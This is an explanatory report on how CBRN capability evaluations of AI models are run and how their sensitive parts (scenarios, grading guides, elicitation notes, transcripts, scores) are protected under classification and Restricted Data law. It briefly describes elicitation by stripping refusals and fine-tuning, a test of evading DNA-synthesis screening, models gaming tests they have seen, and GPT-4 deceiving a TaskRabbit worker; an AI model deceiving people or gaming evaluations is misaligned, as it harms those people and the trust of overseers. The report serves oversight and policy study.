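# Protecting sensitive national-security information in AI evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities

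## What CBRN evaluations are and who runs them

A CBRN evaluation tests how much an AI model could help someone make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. AI companies run these tests on their own models. Government institutes, chiefly in the United States and the United Kingdom, also run them, often before a model is released to the public. Most of the models tested are large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and testers concentrate on "frontier" models, meaning the most capable ones currently available. Writing a good test requires knowing how such weapons work and where attempts to build them tend to fail. Governments keep part of that knowledge secret, and some of the rest is still dangerous to share, so the test, its answers and sometimes the scores need protection.

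Chemical weapons use toxic substances to injure or kill. Biological weapons use disease-causing organisms, or toxins that living things produce. Radiological weapons, such as the "dirty bomb", spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Nuclear weapons get their force from splitting or fusing atomic nuclei. The four pose rather different secrecy problems. Knowledge of nuclear weapons developed mostly inside government programmes, whereas much of the relevant chemistry and biology is also used in medicine, farming and industry, and anyone can read it in a library.

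In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) made an early case for testing general-purpose AI for CBRN capabilities. They argued that a developer can unintentionally produce a model skilled in weapons design, because nobody can fully foresee what a model will learn in training. Their list of nine dangerous capabilities includes "weapons acquisition", which covers gaining access to existing weapons, giving usable instructions for a biological weapon, and making discoveries that could lead to new kinds of weapons. They also proposed, as a rule of thumb, that a model be treated as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it causes harm on its own. Testers who follow this rule first find out what the model can do, and only then whether it would normally refuse.

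### Four kinds of test

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the British government's testing body. In its first year or so of work, it described four kinds of test in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

The cheapest type of evaluation is the question benchmark. Experts write questions and a grading rubric for each, and the model being tested answers them. A second language model usually marks the answers against the rubric, after the testers have checked its marking against that of human experts. A recent example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the testing company Scale AI released in October 2026 with the US government's AI testing centre. The questions are "dual-use", meaning that the same procedure could serve a good purpose or a bad one. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested roughly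 30 frontier models, which answered correctly about half the time, with the best at about 67%. Models that recognised a question as potentially dual-use still answered it in most cases. Scale keeps the questions private because widely circulated tests tend to end up in developers' training data, and a model that has already seen the questions will get an inflated score.

But it's hard to say what 67% means for risk, because the figure doesn't show how the same person would have done with a textbook and a search engine. UK AISI warned against making strong claims based on automated tests alone, and uses them to help decide where to use slower methods.

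In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. They may work through the fixed steps of a scenario, or start from a broad goal and see how far they can get with the model's help. Experts notice things that aren't in any rubric, such as an answer that gets the details wrong but is right about the one point where beginners get stuck. But red-teaming is expensive, and red-teamers cover fewer areas than a benchmark does. UK AISI noted that they usually try each scenario only once.

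Uplift studies come closest to answering the question that governments care about. Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with other sources, so researchers need a comparison group that has only, say, internet search. They can't ask anyone to do the harmful task, so they use a harmless one that draws on the same skills. The research group Active Site ran such a study in a real laboratory in 2025. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND later analysed the participants' transcripts in "Why Didn't LLMs Uplift Novices in the Lab?". According to the summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, the models frequently gave incorrect advice, which suggests that the novices' lack of tacit knowledge (hands-on skill that nobody writes down) was not the only barrier. If so, the result will go out of date quickly. Tacit knowledge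 may stay scarce for a long time, but better models would give better advice, and the models of 2025 are already old.

The remaining kind of evaluation is the agent task, in which testers connect the model to tools and let it work through many steps by itself, correcting its own errors. UK AISI developed these mostly for computer hacking, where the model has to find a hidden piece of text (a "flag") in a target system and can be scored automatically. Success is harder to prove in chemistry and biology. A test there might give the model design software and a harmless target instead of a dangerous one, but someone then has to argue that success on the harmless target predicts success on the dangerous one.

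UK AISI planned to use these methods in tiers. Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checking and reporting. Worrying results would lead to a second round with more manual effort and some red-teaming. If that round showed a jump in capability, several weeks of full red-teaming would follow, and perhaps an uplift study. The scheme depends on the automated tests to flag models that need closer testing, and UK AISI listed how often they would fail to do so as an open question.

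### Elicitation, and models without their safeguards

A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers didn't try hard enough to draw it out. To find the most a model can do, a process called elicitation, testers reword the questions, adjust the settings that control how varied the model's answers are, train the model further on material from the field, and build software that lets it search the internet or query itself repeatedly. UK AISI acknowledged that it had a long way to go before it could claim to draw out as much as a well-motivated attacker might. Testers will overstate the model's ability if they tune their prompts on the same questions that they later score, so they keep one set of tasks for tuning and another for the test.

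Safeguards make it harder to measure what a model can do. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters to block what the refusals miss. A tester who asks the public version about weapons mostly learns how well the refusals work. That is useful, but it doesn't show what an attacker could get by bypassing the refusals or stealing the model. Developers therefore supply a reduced-safeguard model, a version for testing with its refusals and filters weakened or removed. UK AISI asked for both the version meant for release and a "helpful only" version, which has not been trained to refuse. It also asked to be able to switch other safeguards on and off and to train the model further.

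By 2026, testing models with reduced or removed safeguards had become routine in the United States. NIST, the US standards agency, reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that developers frequently supply such models, and that its testing centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The practice improves the tests but creates a new security risk, because a model that answers every weapons question as well as it can is more dangerous than anything the company sells, and it has to be kept somewhere testers can reach it.

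### Three kinds of protected information

UK AISI describes evaluators as working with "extremely sensitive information". That phrase lumps together things that need different handling.

Classified information is information that a government has formally restricted to people with a security clearance and a need to know. In the United States, nuclear weapons information has its own legal category, Restricted Data.

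An information hazard is true information whose spread could enable harm, whatever its legal status.

Commercially confidential information belongs to a company, such as an unreleased model, how it was trained, and the results of internal tests. Users' conversations with the model are grouped with this information because the company has promised its customers to keep them private.

Hazardous information is unclassified more often than one might expect. Suppose that beginners who try to make Agent Q nearly always fail at Step 4, and that Condition K fixes the problem. Three papers in ordinary journals each report a piece of K, and none of them mentions Q. No government produced the information or classified it. An evaluator then writes a test question, "Why does Step 4 fail, and what corrects it?", and a rubric that gives K as the right answer. Both are unclassified, but anyone who reads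 them together learns more than he would from the three papers: which step matters, how to fix it, and that an expert vouches for the fix.

The distinction matters because it affects who decides whether an item is sensitive. A government can say whether it is classified, and a company can say whether it is confidential. There may be no authority to ask about an item that is hazardous but unclassified, so whoever holds it has to judge. The transcript of one red-teaming session can easily contain all three kinds: a scenario from an intelligence agency, a dangerous answer, and evidence of what an unannounced product can do.

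### Who holds what

Developers hold the weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the company's filters or monitoring. Developers also hold the users' conversations. Shevlane and colleagues thought that nothing could substitute for a developer's internal testing, because developers know their own models best. Companies mainly lack the secret part of weapons knowledge. In *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, said it turned to the US government instead of assessing nuclear risk alone because nuclear weapons information is sensitive.

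Its partner was the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy (DOE) responsible for nuclear weapons. NNSA employs the weapons scientists and holds the classified files. According to DOE's *AI* page, NNSA leads the US government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk, while the department helps coordinate assessments of chemical, biological and other threats.

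The main American body for evaluating chemical and biological weapons risks is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit within NIST. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. Most documents about its testing still call it CAISI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its remit is to lead *unclassified* evaluations of national-security risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It draws on other agencies' deeper knowledge through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists among the founding members the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security,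 the National Institutes of Health and ten of the national laboratories. More than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026.

UK AISI does much of the work that the United States divides among several organisations. It tests for chemical and biological misuse, and as a state body it can build national-security information into its tests. It also holds companies' secrets. It splits its staff into groups with named lists and separate access, and gives each company and each testing exercise its own code name.

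Outside evaluators, such as Scale AI and SecureBio, hold question sets and have specialists on call. They can work for several clients and publish more freely than a government can, but a private firm's technical expertise doesn't automatically give it access to classified material.

Governments founded the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UK took over as coordinator when the group changed its name, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The Network is a forum,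 and its main product so far is shared methods. In 2026 it finished its first best-practice guide, on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, elicitation, and running tests.

### Why the pieces don't fit together

UK AISI found that tracing a realistic path from an AI model to an attack often requires highly sensitive information about specific routes to harm and the people who might take them. Without this information, testers may measure only a model's general knowledge of chemistry, not whether it could help someone carry out an attack.

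The model belongs to a company, which could record any questions a government sends to its computers. UK AISI therefore wanted guarantees that developers would not log its tests. If the government asks for the weights instead, the company has to hand over its most valuable asset. After the test, someone must tell the developer what to fix, and UK AISI was still working out how to disclose findings that touch on national security. The NNSA and Anthropic faced similar constraints when they built a filter for nuclear questions. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains that they checked the filter on artificial examples because the agency had to keep some information classified and the company had to protect user data.

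The risk also crosses borders, because a company can release a model in California and have users in Nairobi and Seoul the same day. Governments there have good reason to want to know what the tests found, and the Network they belong to includes countries with very different security ties to the United States and the United Kingdom.

*Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) reports on discussions that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, held with nuclear security experts, who also began from the difficulty of making progress without classified information. The suggested way around this was to look upstream of weapons development, at the physical and cyber security of nuclear facilities and materials. The experts ranked the theft of material potentially usable in a nuclear device among the most severe outcomes. This approach seems sensible for nuclear weapons,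 which can't be built without the material. It doesn't remove the secrecy problem entirely, because the weak points of a guarded facility aren't usually public either. It probably transfers badly to biology, where starting materials are much easier to obtain and lack of knowledge is a larger part of the barrier.

### The position in autumn 2026

Governments and developers increasingly discuss CBRN risk in terms of capability thresholds, which are specific abilities that a test can detect and that should trigger a response, such as stronger safeguards. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 27 countries and the EU recognised that governments have a significant role in setting these thresholds. However, UK AISI said at the time that a shared framework for them still had to be built, and the Network's 2026 guide is about how to test. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a paper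 from Harvard's Belfer Center, reports that developers, in their model reports, and the risk teams at UK AISI and CAISI now treat a major AI-enabled biological or chemical attack as a credible possibility. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News's *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. This is the company's own account, and it is far from proof that anyone meant to build a weapon. CAISI's formal role has grown, with new agreements in May 2026 that allow for testing in classified settings, but its resources look small for that role. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that CAISI is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

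## Which parts of an evaluation are sensitive

In the earlier made-up test question about Agent Q, beginners who try to make Q fail at Step 4, Condition K solves the problem, and an evaluator wants to know whether a model can tell them this. Testing a model on that single question involves several documents: a threat scenario, the question, a reference answer with a grading guide, notes on elicitation, the model's transcript, a score and, if the score is worrying enough, a fix. People who disagree about whether "the evaluation" should be secret often have different documents in mind.

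### One test item from start to finish

An evaluation starts with a threat scenario, such as "Two people with science degrees try to make Agent Q by Route 2 in a rented laboratory." Someone who read only this scenario would learn which agent and route the experts think amateurs could manage, which is hard to work out from the open literature. Evaluators need the scenario to choose their questions, because there are far more questions about dangerous science than anyone has time to mark, and most have no bearing on whether an attack would succeed. Companies publish only vague scenarios. Anthropic says only that it worries about significant help to people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on reporting biological tests advises evaluators to share fully specified scenarios only with trusted contacts, and to keep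 those for the gravest threats mostly private.

A reader of the next question, "Why does Step 4 fail, and what corrects it?", learns that Step 4 fails and that somebody thought this worth asking about, which isn't much on its own. The evaluator asks about Step 4 because a model that explains only the easy steps is little use to someone stuck on a hard one. Anthropic describes the processes it tests as prone to failure, frequently with one or more "bottleneck steps".

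The reference answer and grading guide show which answers are right, which are close and which fail. For example, a guide might allot full marks for answer K, half marks for L because it helps but not enough, and no marks for M, a common mistake. Without the guide, two markers would grade the same reply differently, and a language model used as a marker may know no more about the subject than the model being tested.

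The elicitation notes record how the testers got the best answer they could: "Refused the plain question. Gave K after we added a search tool and trained it on 300 worked examples." A reader learns little about Q but a lot about how to get help from similar models, and the same method may work for Agent R. The evaluator has to record these details because nobody can interpret a score without knowing how hard the testers tried. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many experts want elicitation methods made public, but there is no consensus, and a possible compromise is to publish only the hours spent or the general approach.

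Elicitation can also produce a dangerous model, which evaluators then have to protect along with their written records. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, to be as capable in biology as they could make it, because an attacker could try the same. The gpt-oss models did well on long written biology questions but fell far short of human experts on some other tasks.

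Unlike the other parts of an evaluation, the transcript can't be judged for sensitivity until an expert has read it. The model may give K, something useful that the grading guide doesn't mention, or confident nonsense, and a non-expert can't tell which. Once an expert has marked the answer correct, the transcript is probably the most dangerous document in the file, since it contains the question, a full explanation and confirmation that the explanation is right. The evaluator keeps it to check the marking and to show the developer what happened.

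A score might be "Model X, Step 4: right in 8 of 10 attempts". A reader who sees only this score learns that Model X is good at something called Step 4. The developer and the government need the score to decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards.

The last sensitive part is the fix, because the developer has to be told what to block. An instruction to filter out "K in connection with Q" reveals K. NNSA and Anthropic faced this problem with their nuclear filter. NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that distinguish worrying conversations from harmless ones. According to Anthropic, NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed the company's staff to see it.

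A description of a weakness in a model helps anyone who wants to exploit it, but much less so once the developer has fixed the weakness. The Frontier Model Forum suggests sharing such findings more widely after the fix, or after a set period such as 12 months. That doesn't work for a model whose weights are already public, because the developer can't recall the copies. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024), a submission to the US government on AI models built for biology, argues that looking for gaps in an open model's safeguards does no good if nobody can close them, and could teach attackers how to get round the safeguards.

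### Leaks that contain no instructions

Suppose the evaluator writes 100 questions about making Agent Q, deletes the answers and shares the rest. Sixty of the questions concern Step 4. Just by counting them, a reader learns where the experts think the difficulty lies, and so where to spend his time and money. A list of topics with the number of questions under each would reveal nearly as much. If there are no questions about Route 1, a reader might also infer that the experts think it doesn't work. The Frontier Model Forum recommends publishing one example question, with hazardous details such as the name of the virus removed. Publishing only one also hides how the rest are distributed across topics.

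A grading guide can reveal an answer without stating it. Suppose an attacker has narrowed the possible solutions to Step 4 to K, L and M. If he sees a multiple-choice question listing all three and an answer key containing only the letter A, he can identify the right one. Similarly, an official who marks a stranger's guess "correct" discloses that the guess is right, even if the stranger supplied every word of it.

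Detailed scores can also show an attacker which model to use for each part of a task. Suppose Models X and Y each answer 50 of 100 questions correctly. The totals give him no reason to prefer either, but the breakdown shows that X got 35 of the 40 easier questions and 15 of the 60 on Step 4, while Y got 10 of the easier ones and 40 on Step 4. He can then use Y for Step 4 and X for the rest. He also learns not to trust X on Step 4, which may help him more, because a beginner's main trouble with a chatbot is that its good and bad advice sound alike. The Frontier Model Forum advises against drawing attention to models that are both especially good at producing harmful information and poorly safeguarded. It allows for naming a model that is already public, on the grounds that outside security experts can then help fix the problem.

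### Why the four domains differ

For a nuclear test item, the developer lacks a reliable reference answer. It can write a question about Device N and collect the model's reply, but it can't grade the reply with any confidence without the classified knowledge. A clever physicist hired by the developer might well guess the answer, but only the government can confirm the guess, and confirming it could itself disclose Restricted Data.

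The government therefore has to grade the answers itself. Anthropic says NNSA staff red-teamed Claude in a secure environment for a year before work on the filter began. According to its November 2025 documentation for Claude Opus 4.5, the agency shares only "high-level metrics and guidance" with the company, so Anthropic can learn roughly how concerned to be without finding out which answers were right.

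Biology is nearly the reverse. Every step for Agent Q may already be in journals, and a company can hire people qualified to mark the answers. The sensitive information is which papers matter, how to troubleshoot, and whatever can be written down of the hands-on skill that journals leave out. A test of textbook facts is safe to share but reveals little about risk, and the closer the questions get to the obstacles that stop real attempts, the more harm they could do if they leaked.

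The harm a stolen grading guide could do depends partly on how much tacit knowledge matters, which is unsettled. If hands-on skill is the main barrier, a thief with the guide still can't carry out Step 4, but if written advice can replace much of that skill, the guide gives him most of what he lacks. Anthropic reports that the experts it surveyed generally think tacit knowledge is important, though some suspect that people overrate it as a barrier. The company has paid for longer studies to find out.

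Testing AI models that work with genetic sequences or proteins instead of ordinary language is a separate problem. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security notes that a chatbot can spread existing information to many more people, whereas a biological model could produce new information, such as a change that makes a pathogen spread more easily. Assessing such an output is also hazardous. Software that reliably predicts how dangerous a design is would help someone search for more dangerous designs, and a laboratory check could leave behind a working procedure or even the organism itself. The centre recommended using harmless substitutes wherever possible and thought evaluators did not need to generate the dangerous designs at all. It also warned that foreign observers could mistake US government tests of this kind for work on offensive weapons, which would make even the existence of a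 test sensitive.

Chemistry seems closer to biology than to nuclear physics because private experts can grade the answers, but developers seem to have done less chemical testing. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own for Opus 4.5. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, it did no dedicated red-teaming on chemical weapons and relied on monitoring and on filters for weapons content with no legitimate use. There may therefore be less chemical test material to protect, though the lack of testing is a concern.

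Very little is public about radiological tests. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) quotes an NNSA official on the need to test whether models produce outputs that pose "nuclear or radiological risks". Anthropic leaves nuclear and radiological testing to the agency and publishes no results for either. It also doesn't give an example of a radiological question or describe how one would be scored. A dirty bomb needs no secret physics, and the main obstacle is getting radioactive material, so the sensitive part of a radiological test item is probably information about where that material is and how well it is guarded, though this is a guess.

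### The hazards as researchers listed them in 2023

Shevlane and colleagues anticipated much of this in 2023, before most current tests existed. They warned that running dangerous-capability tests and reporting on them could do harm in four ways, the first of which was spreading the capabilities themselves.

They identified four things that could spread them: results, datasets, elicitation techniques and trained models. Results could encourage a government to start a weapons programme by showing that a weapon is feasible. They recalled a remark that the most valuable secret about the atomic bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. Datasets are dangerous even if no person reads them, because someone can train another model on them. For trained models, they distinguished between using standard methods to make a model dangerous and inventing new ones. They compared inventing new methods to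 "gain-of-function" research, in which virologists give a virus new abilities, and thought that it might need very high security and a demanding risk assessment.

Shevlane and colleagues also worried about competition. Scores on dangerous tasks tend to rise with a model's general ability, so a rival who sees them before release gets an idea of how capable the new model is and may cut corners to catch up. They suggested that developers tell one another only when a model passes some high threshold, and withhold the details until release.

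They also feared superficial safety, where models learn to pass a test without becoming any safer. If the test questions reach a developer, this can happen by accident, through the leak into training data that Scale AI guards against, or on purpose, as when Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests. Their remedy was to keep some tests private, so a question can be worth hiding even if it is harmless.

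Finally, a test can hurt someone while it is running. One example is an evaluation of GPT-4 in which testers used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs site. In biology, the equivalent would be a laboratory accident.

The concern about revealing that something is possible is the most outdated of these concerns, since companies now announce it themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classes all three GPT-5.6 models as "High capability" for biological and chemical risk. But an attacker can't tell from the label alone whether the testers found something or were being careful. In *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI explained that it had applied the same label to an earlier product as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

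### What system cards leave out

A system card is a developer's description of a new model and the tests run on it. The Opus 5 card includes a fair number of scores. For example, Anthropic reports that the model scored 0.59 on a set of virology questions with images, where human experts averaged 0.221. The card describes the biological tasks and the scores Anthropic would consider notable, but doesn't include the questions.

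One task tests whether a model can design genetic material that gets past the safety checks of companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic says Opus 5 did this for 7 of 10 pathogens on at least one checking method, though the company isn't confident the result would carry over to the real world. The text also leaves out the names of the pathogens and methods. With those names, an attacker could learn from the result which pathogens to try.

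Developers sometimes withhold harmless material. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics gave Anthropic two design and prediction tasks, one of which uses viruses that don't cause disease and are used in gene therapy. The sequences are unpublished, so Anthropic is confident that no model was trained on them. Publishing them would spoil the test but wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. An outsider who knows only that a dataset is private can't tell whether its owner is worried about an attack or an inflated score. The two risks call for different handling, because a developer can replace a spoiled test but can't take back hazardous information.

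Anthropic says in the Opus 4.5 card that it doesn't publish the results of its nuclear and radiological evaluations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 mentions only chemical and biological weapons in its summary of the weapons-related tests run under the company's safety policy. This doesn't show that NNSA has stopped testing, since the agency's work could continue without appearing in that summary.

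Different readers also get different amounts of detail. Anthropic said that CAISI and UK AISI would receive a "minimally redacted" copy of the report on Opus 4.5's capabilities. By contrast, the company's public summary page for Claude Sonnet 5.5 mostly gives the conclusion. Anthropic says there that it treats the model as able to give significant help with known chemical and biological weapons, and that it applied the same protections as for Opus 5.

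All this makes the developer's conclusions harder to check. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence on another model, Claude Mythos 5.1, agreed with Anthropic that the model probably couldn't replace the rare specialists needed to design a new chemical or biological weapon. However, the finding rested heavily on the judgement of possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons, and the reviewers couldn't examine that judgement.

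They could get further where Anthropic had published its test conditions. In one of Dyno's tasks, the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes). The *Review of the CB risk determination* puts the human participants' resources at 2 to 10 times the model's, so the test may understate what the model can do. A time limit or a token budget seems unlikely to help anyone build a weapon, so developers could probably publish many more details of this kind at little risk.

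### If the facts are already public

One objection to this secrecy is that K came from three ordinary papers that anyone can read, so withholding a grading guide that repeats them seems pointless. Secrecy also prevents outside scientists from checking the marking or reusing the test. The Frontier Model Forum itself says that sharing more can increase public trust and make studies easier to replicate.

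Compiling and verifying public facts still adds value, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the literature offers twelve plausible cures for Step 4, only K works, and each takes two weeks to try. Someone who tries them in random order would need 6.5 attempts on average, or 13 weeks, while someone with the grading guide would need one attempt, or two weeks.

Now suppose that five steps have the same problem. If he can tell whether each step has worked as he goes, he needs 65 weeks without the guide and 10 weeks with it. If he can't tell until the end, he faces nearly 250,000 combinations (12 to the power of 5) without the guide, but with it he can still go straight to the right one. So verification helps a beginner most when he learns least from his own failures. Each failed attempt also uses up materials and gives the police another chance to notice him.

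The objection is also hard to reconcile with the purpose of these evaluations. If public facts scattered online were as useful as the same facts selected, explained and checked, a model that only repeated public facts could never provide uplift over an internet search, and there would be little point in looking for it. A verified answer key would also correct the kind of wrong advice that models gave novices in the 2025 laboratory study.

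The objection holds for isolated facts and for collections that are already public. For example, Anthropic reported Opus 4.5's scores on four parts of LAB-Bench, a set of questions about laboratory research. Anyone can download the questions, so hiding them would be pointless. The useful comparison is between what a reader could do with the whole collection and what they could do after a few days with a search engine. United States secrecy law also allows a compilation of unclassified facts to be classified.

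The same reasoning applies to documents that different organisations release separately. One institute might publish its numbered question headings without answers, and a company might publish a model's score for each number. Each could reasonably decide that its own document was safe, but a reader with both would know which steps the experts consider hard and which model to ask about them.

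## The laws that decide who may see the information

Suppose the institute plans to publish its question headings and the company plans to publish its scores, and an official notices that the two documents are dangerous together. Whether she can stop them depends mostly on whether a government produced or controls the information and whether the subject is nuclear. US law treats nuclear weapons very differently from biological and chemical ones, even when the danger is similar.

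### Ordinary classification

Most American secrets about chemical and biological weapons come under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). An official can classify information under the order only if four conditions hold:

- The official has classification authority, which belongs to the president, the vice president, agency heads and people they delegate it to.
- The government owns or controls the information, or it was produced by or for the government.
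- The information falls into one of eight categories, one of which is "the development, production, or use of weapons of mass destruction".
- The official can identify or describe the damage to national security that a leak could reasonably be expected to cause.

The expected damage also sets the level: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. An official with significant doubt about the need to classify something must leave it unclassified.

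The condition about ownership and control matters most for AI evaluations. Suppose a biologist at a private firm works out from journals that K fixes Step 4 and writes a note about it for the firm's own test. No official can classify the note under the order, however dangerous it is, but one could if she had written it under a government contract. A contractor who thinks she has produced something that needs classifying must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide.

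Anyone who extracts or summarises classified information must carry its markings over to the new document, so evaluators who work from secret documents don't need a new classification decision. For example, if an official writes ten test questions from a secret report on failed attempts at Agent Q, the questions are probably secret too.

Officials can also classify a collection of unclassified items if it reveals a connection that the separate items don't, and if that connection would qualify as secret. A government analyst's list of the three papers on K could meet this test, since none of the papers mentions Q and the list connects them to Q. But the ownership condition still applies, so officials couldn't use this rule against a private institute and a company that each published half of the information.

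Anyone who reads classified information must have a clearance, a need to know and a signed non-disclosure agreement. Company employees can meet these conditions, and those at defence contractors have done so for decades. It is harder for AI developers because normally only US citizens can get a clearance, and many AI researchers are not citizens. The same rules apply to leaked information, which stays classified until an official decides otherwise, even if newspapers have published it.

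### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or on the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has removed the data from the category. Lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified" because it is secret from the start, without an official having to classify it. According to *Security Classification of Information*, when Congress passed the original act in 1946, it was continuing the strict controls of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The doctrine is an interpretation of the act. The Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group, which reviewed the Department of Energy's secrecy rules after about 50 years of practice, described it as "inferred"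 from the act.

*Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), in the Code of Federal Regulations, contains the department's working rules. New information that fits the definition is presumed secret until the department's Director of Classification rules on it. The director considers factors including how widely known the information is, whether it would help terrorists or another country get a weapon, and whether publication would benefit the public. If the director has significant doubt, the information can't be classified. The director presumes that basic science, civilian power reactors and the general effects of nuclear weapons are unclassified, and that detailed designs of nuclear explosives are secret, even for retired weapons. A test question is therefore not secret just because it mentions plutonium.

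The rule on compilations for Restricted Data is broader than the one in the executive order. Officials can classify a combination of unclassified facts that together reveal classified information. They can also classify a large set of unclassified items if its selection, arrangement or completeness adds enough value. Two hundred unclassified questions about Device N could therefore become Restricted Data as a set if an expert's selection adds enough value.

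People with access to Restricted Data must also follow a "no comment" rule. If they see something in the open literature that may be Restricted Data, they must not confirm whether it is classified or accurate. This helps explain why a government scientist can't simply grade a company's answers to nuclear questions and return them. In a 2024 presidential directive, the *Memorandum on Advancing the United States*, the White House nonetheless told NNSA to develop the ability to test AI models with Restricted Data.

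A private company can apply for a permit to see some Restricted Data, but the Code of Federal Regulations' *10 CFR 725.6* (1976) excludes Top Secret information and anything about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons from these permits. A developer who needs that information has to get it through cleared staff and a specific arrangement with the government.

### United States v. Progressive

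In 1979 a freelance writer, Howard Morland, wrote an article for the magazine *The Progressive* explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The managing editor asked the Department of Energy to verify its technical accuracy. Officials replied that much of it was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. When the magazine said it would publish anyway, the government sued.

Morland maintained that his information was already public. The government disputed this, but also argued that it didn't matter. In a brief quoted by the New York Law Journal, government lawyers wrote that some of the material might be Morland's "original work product" but would still be Restricted Data. They also claimed that the government could censor information from public sources once someone had combined it into something sufficiently harmful.

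In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Warren (1979) barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing the disputed parts of Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb while the case continued. He thought nobody could build the bomb from the article alone, because that takes a large industry and a team of skilled scientists. But he thought the article could help a medium-sized country move faster by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He noted that even where the facts were public, Morland had needed skill to pick out the relevant ones and ask the right questions. The case for protecting a grading guide is much the same, because a guide can also show which public facts matter.

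The ruling is narrower than the government's argument. Warren found that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb that he couldn't find in public sources, so he didn't have to decide whether a summary of only published facts could be Restricted Data.

The lawsuit itself gave information away, because asking a court to suppress the article confirmed that Morland had got something important right. According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), the magazine later asked for the injunction to be lifted, arguing that the key concepts were already in the public domain. Other newspapers then printed similar material, and the government gave up. MTSU's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* dates the article's publication to November 1979.

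Biology came up even then, when the Federation of American Scientists told the court that recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different sources, might one day produce means of destruction that ought not to be published. Congress has never passed a "born secret" law for biology, so the government would have had no equivalent statute to rely on if Morland had written about Agent Q from private sources.

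### Could a model's answer be born secret?

A chatbot might combine published physics into a correct but unpublished detail about Device N. In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Zhang and Henderson think there is a high chance that a court would treat this as communicating Restricted Data, even if the model never saw a secret document. The act makes it a crime to communicate such data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to do so. They note that Warren seemed to assume the magazine had "reason to believe" this once he had found the information harmful. By the same reasoning, a developer that had warned the public about its models' weapons knowledge would struggle to argue that it had no reason to believe the data would be misused. If they are right, the law gives developers a reason not to test their models, because testing them and reporting the danger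 creates evidence that could be used against the developer.

Zhang and Henderson distinguish between open and closed models. The developer of a closed model can filter its answers, so perhaps only the answers would be secret. Anyone can download an open model and remove its filters, so its weights might be Restricted Data as soon as training puts the information into them.

Privately generated information may not be secret automatically. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify it as Restricted Data. They must do so in writing, can't delegate the decision, and must announce it in the Federal Register, though without details. This decision would seem unnecessary if the information were secret from the moment it was created. It's also hard to imagine either official doing this for the answers of a chatbot with millions of users.

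But another part of the same regulations supports their argument. Anyone who produces matter that may contain Restricted Data and intends to release it to the public must first have the Department of Energy review it. The regulations define "matter" to include electronic information in any form. Read literally, this rule could require a company to submit a powerful open model for review before release, though it is unclear whether a court would read it that way.

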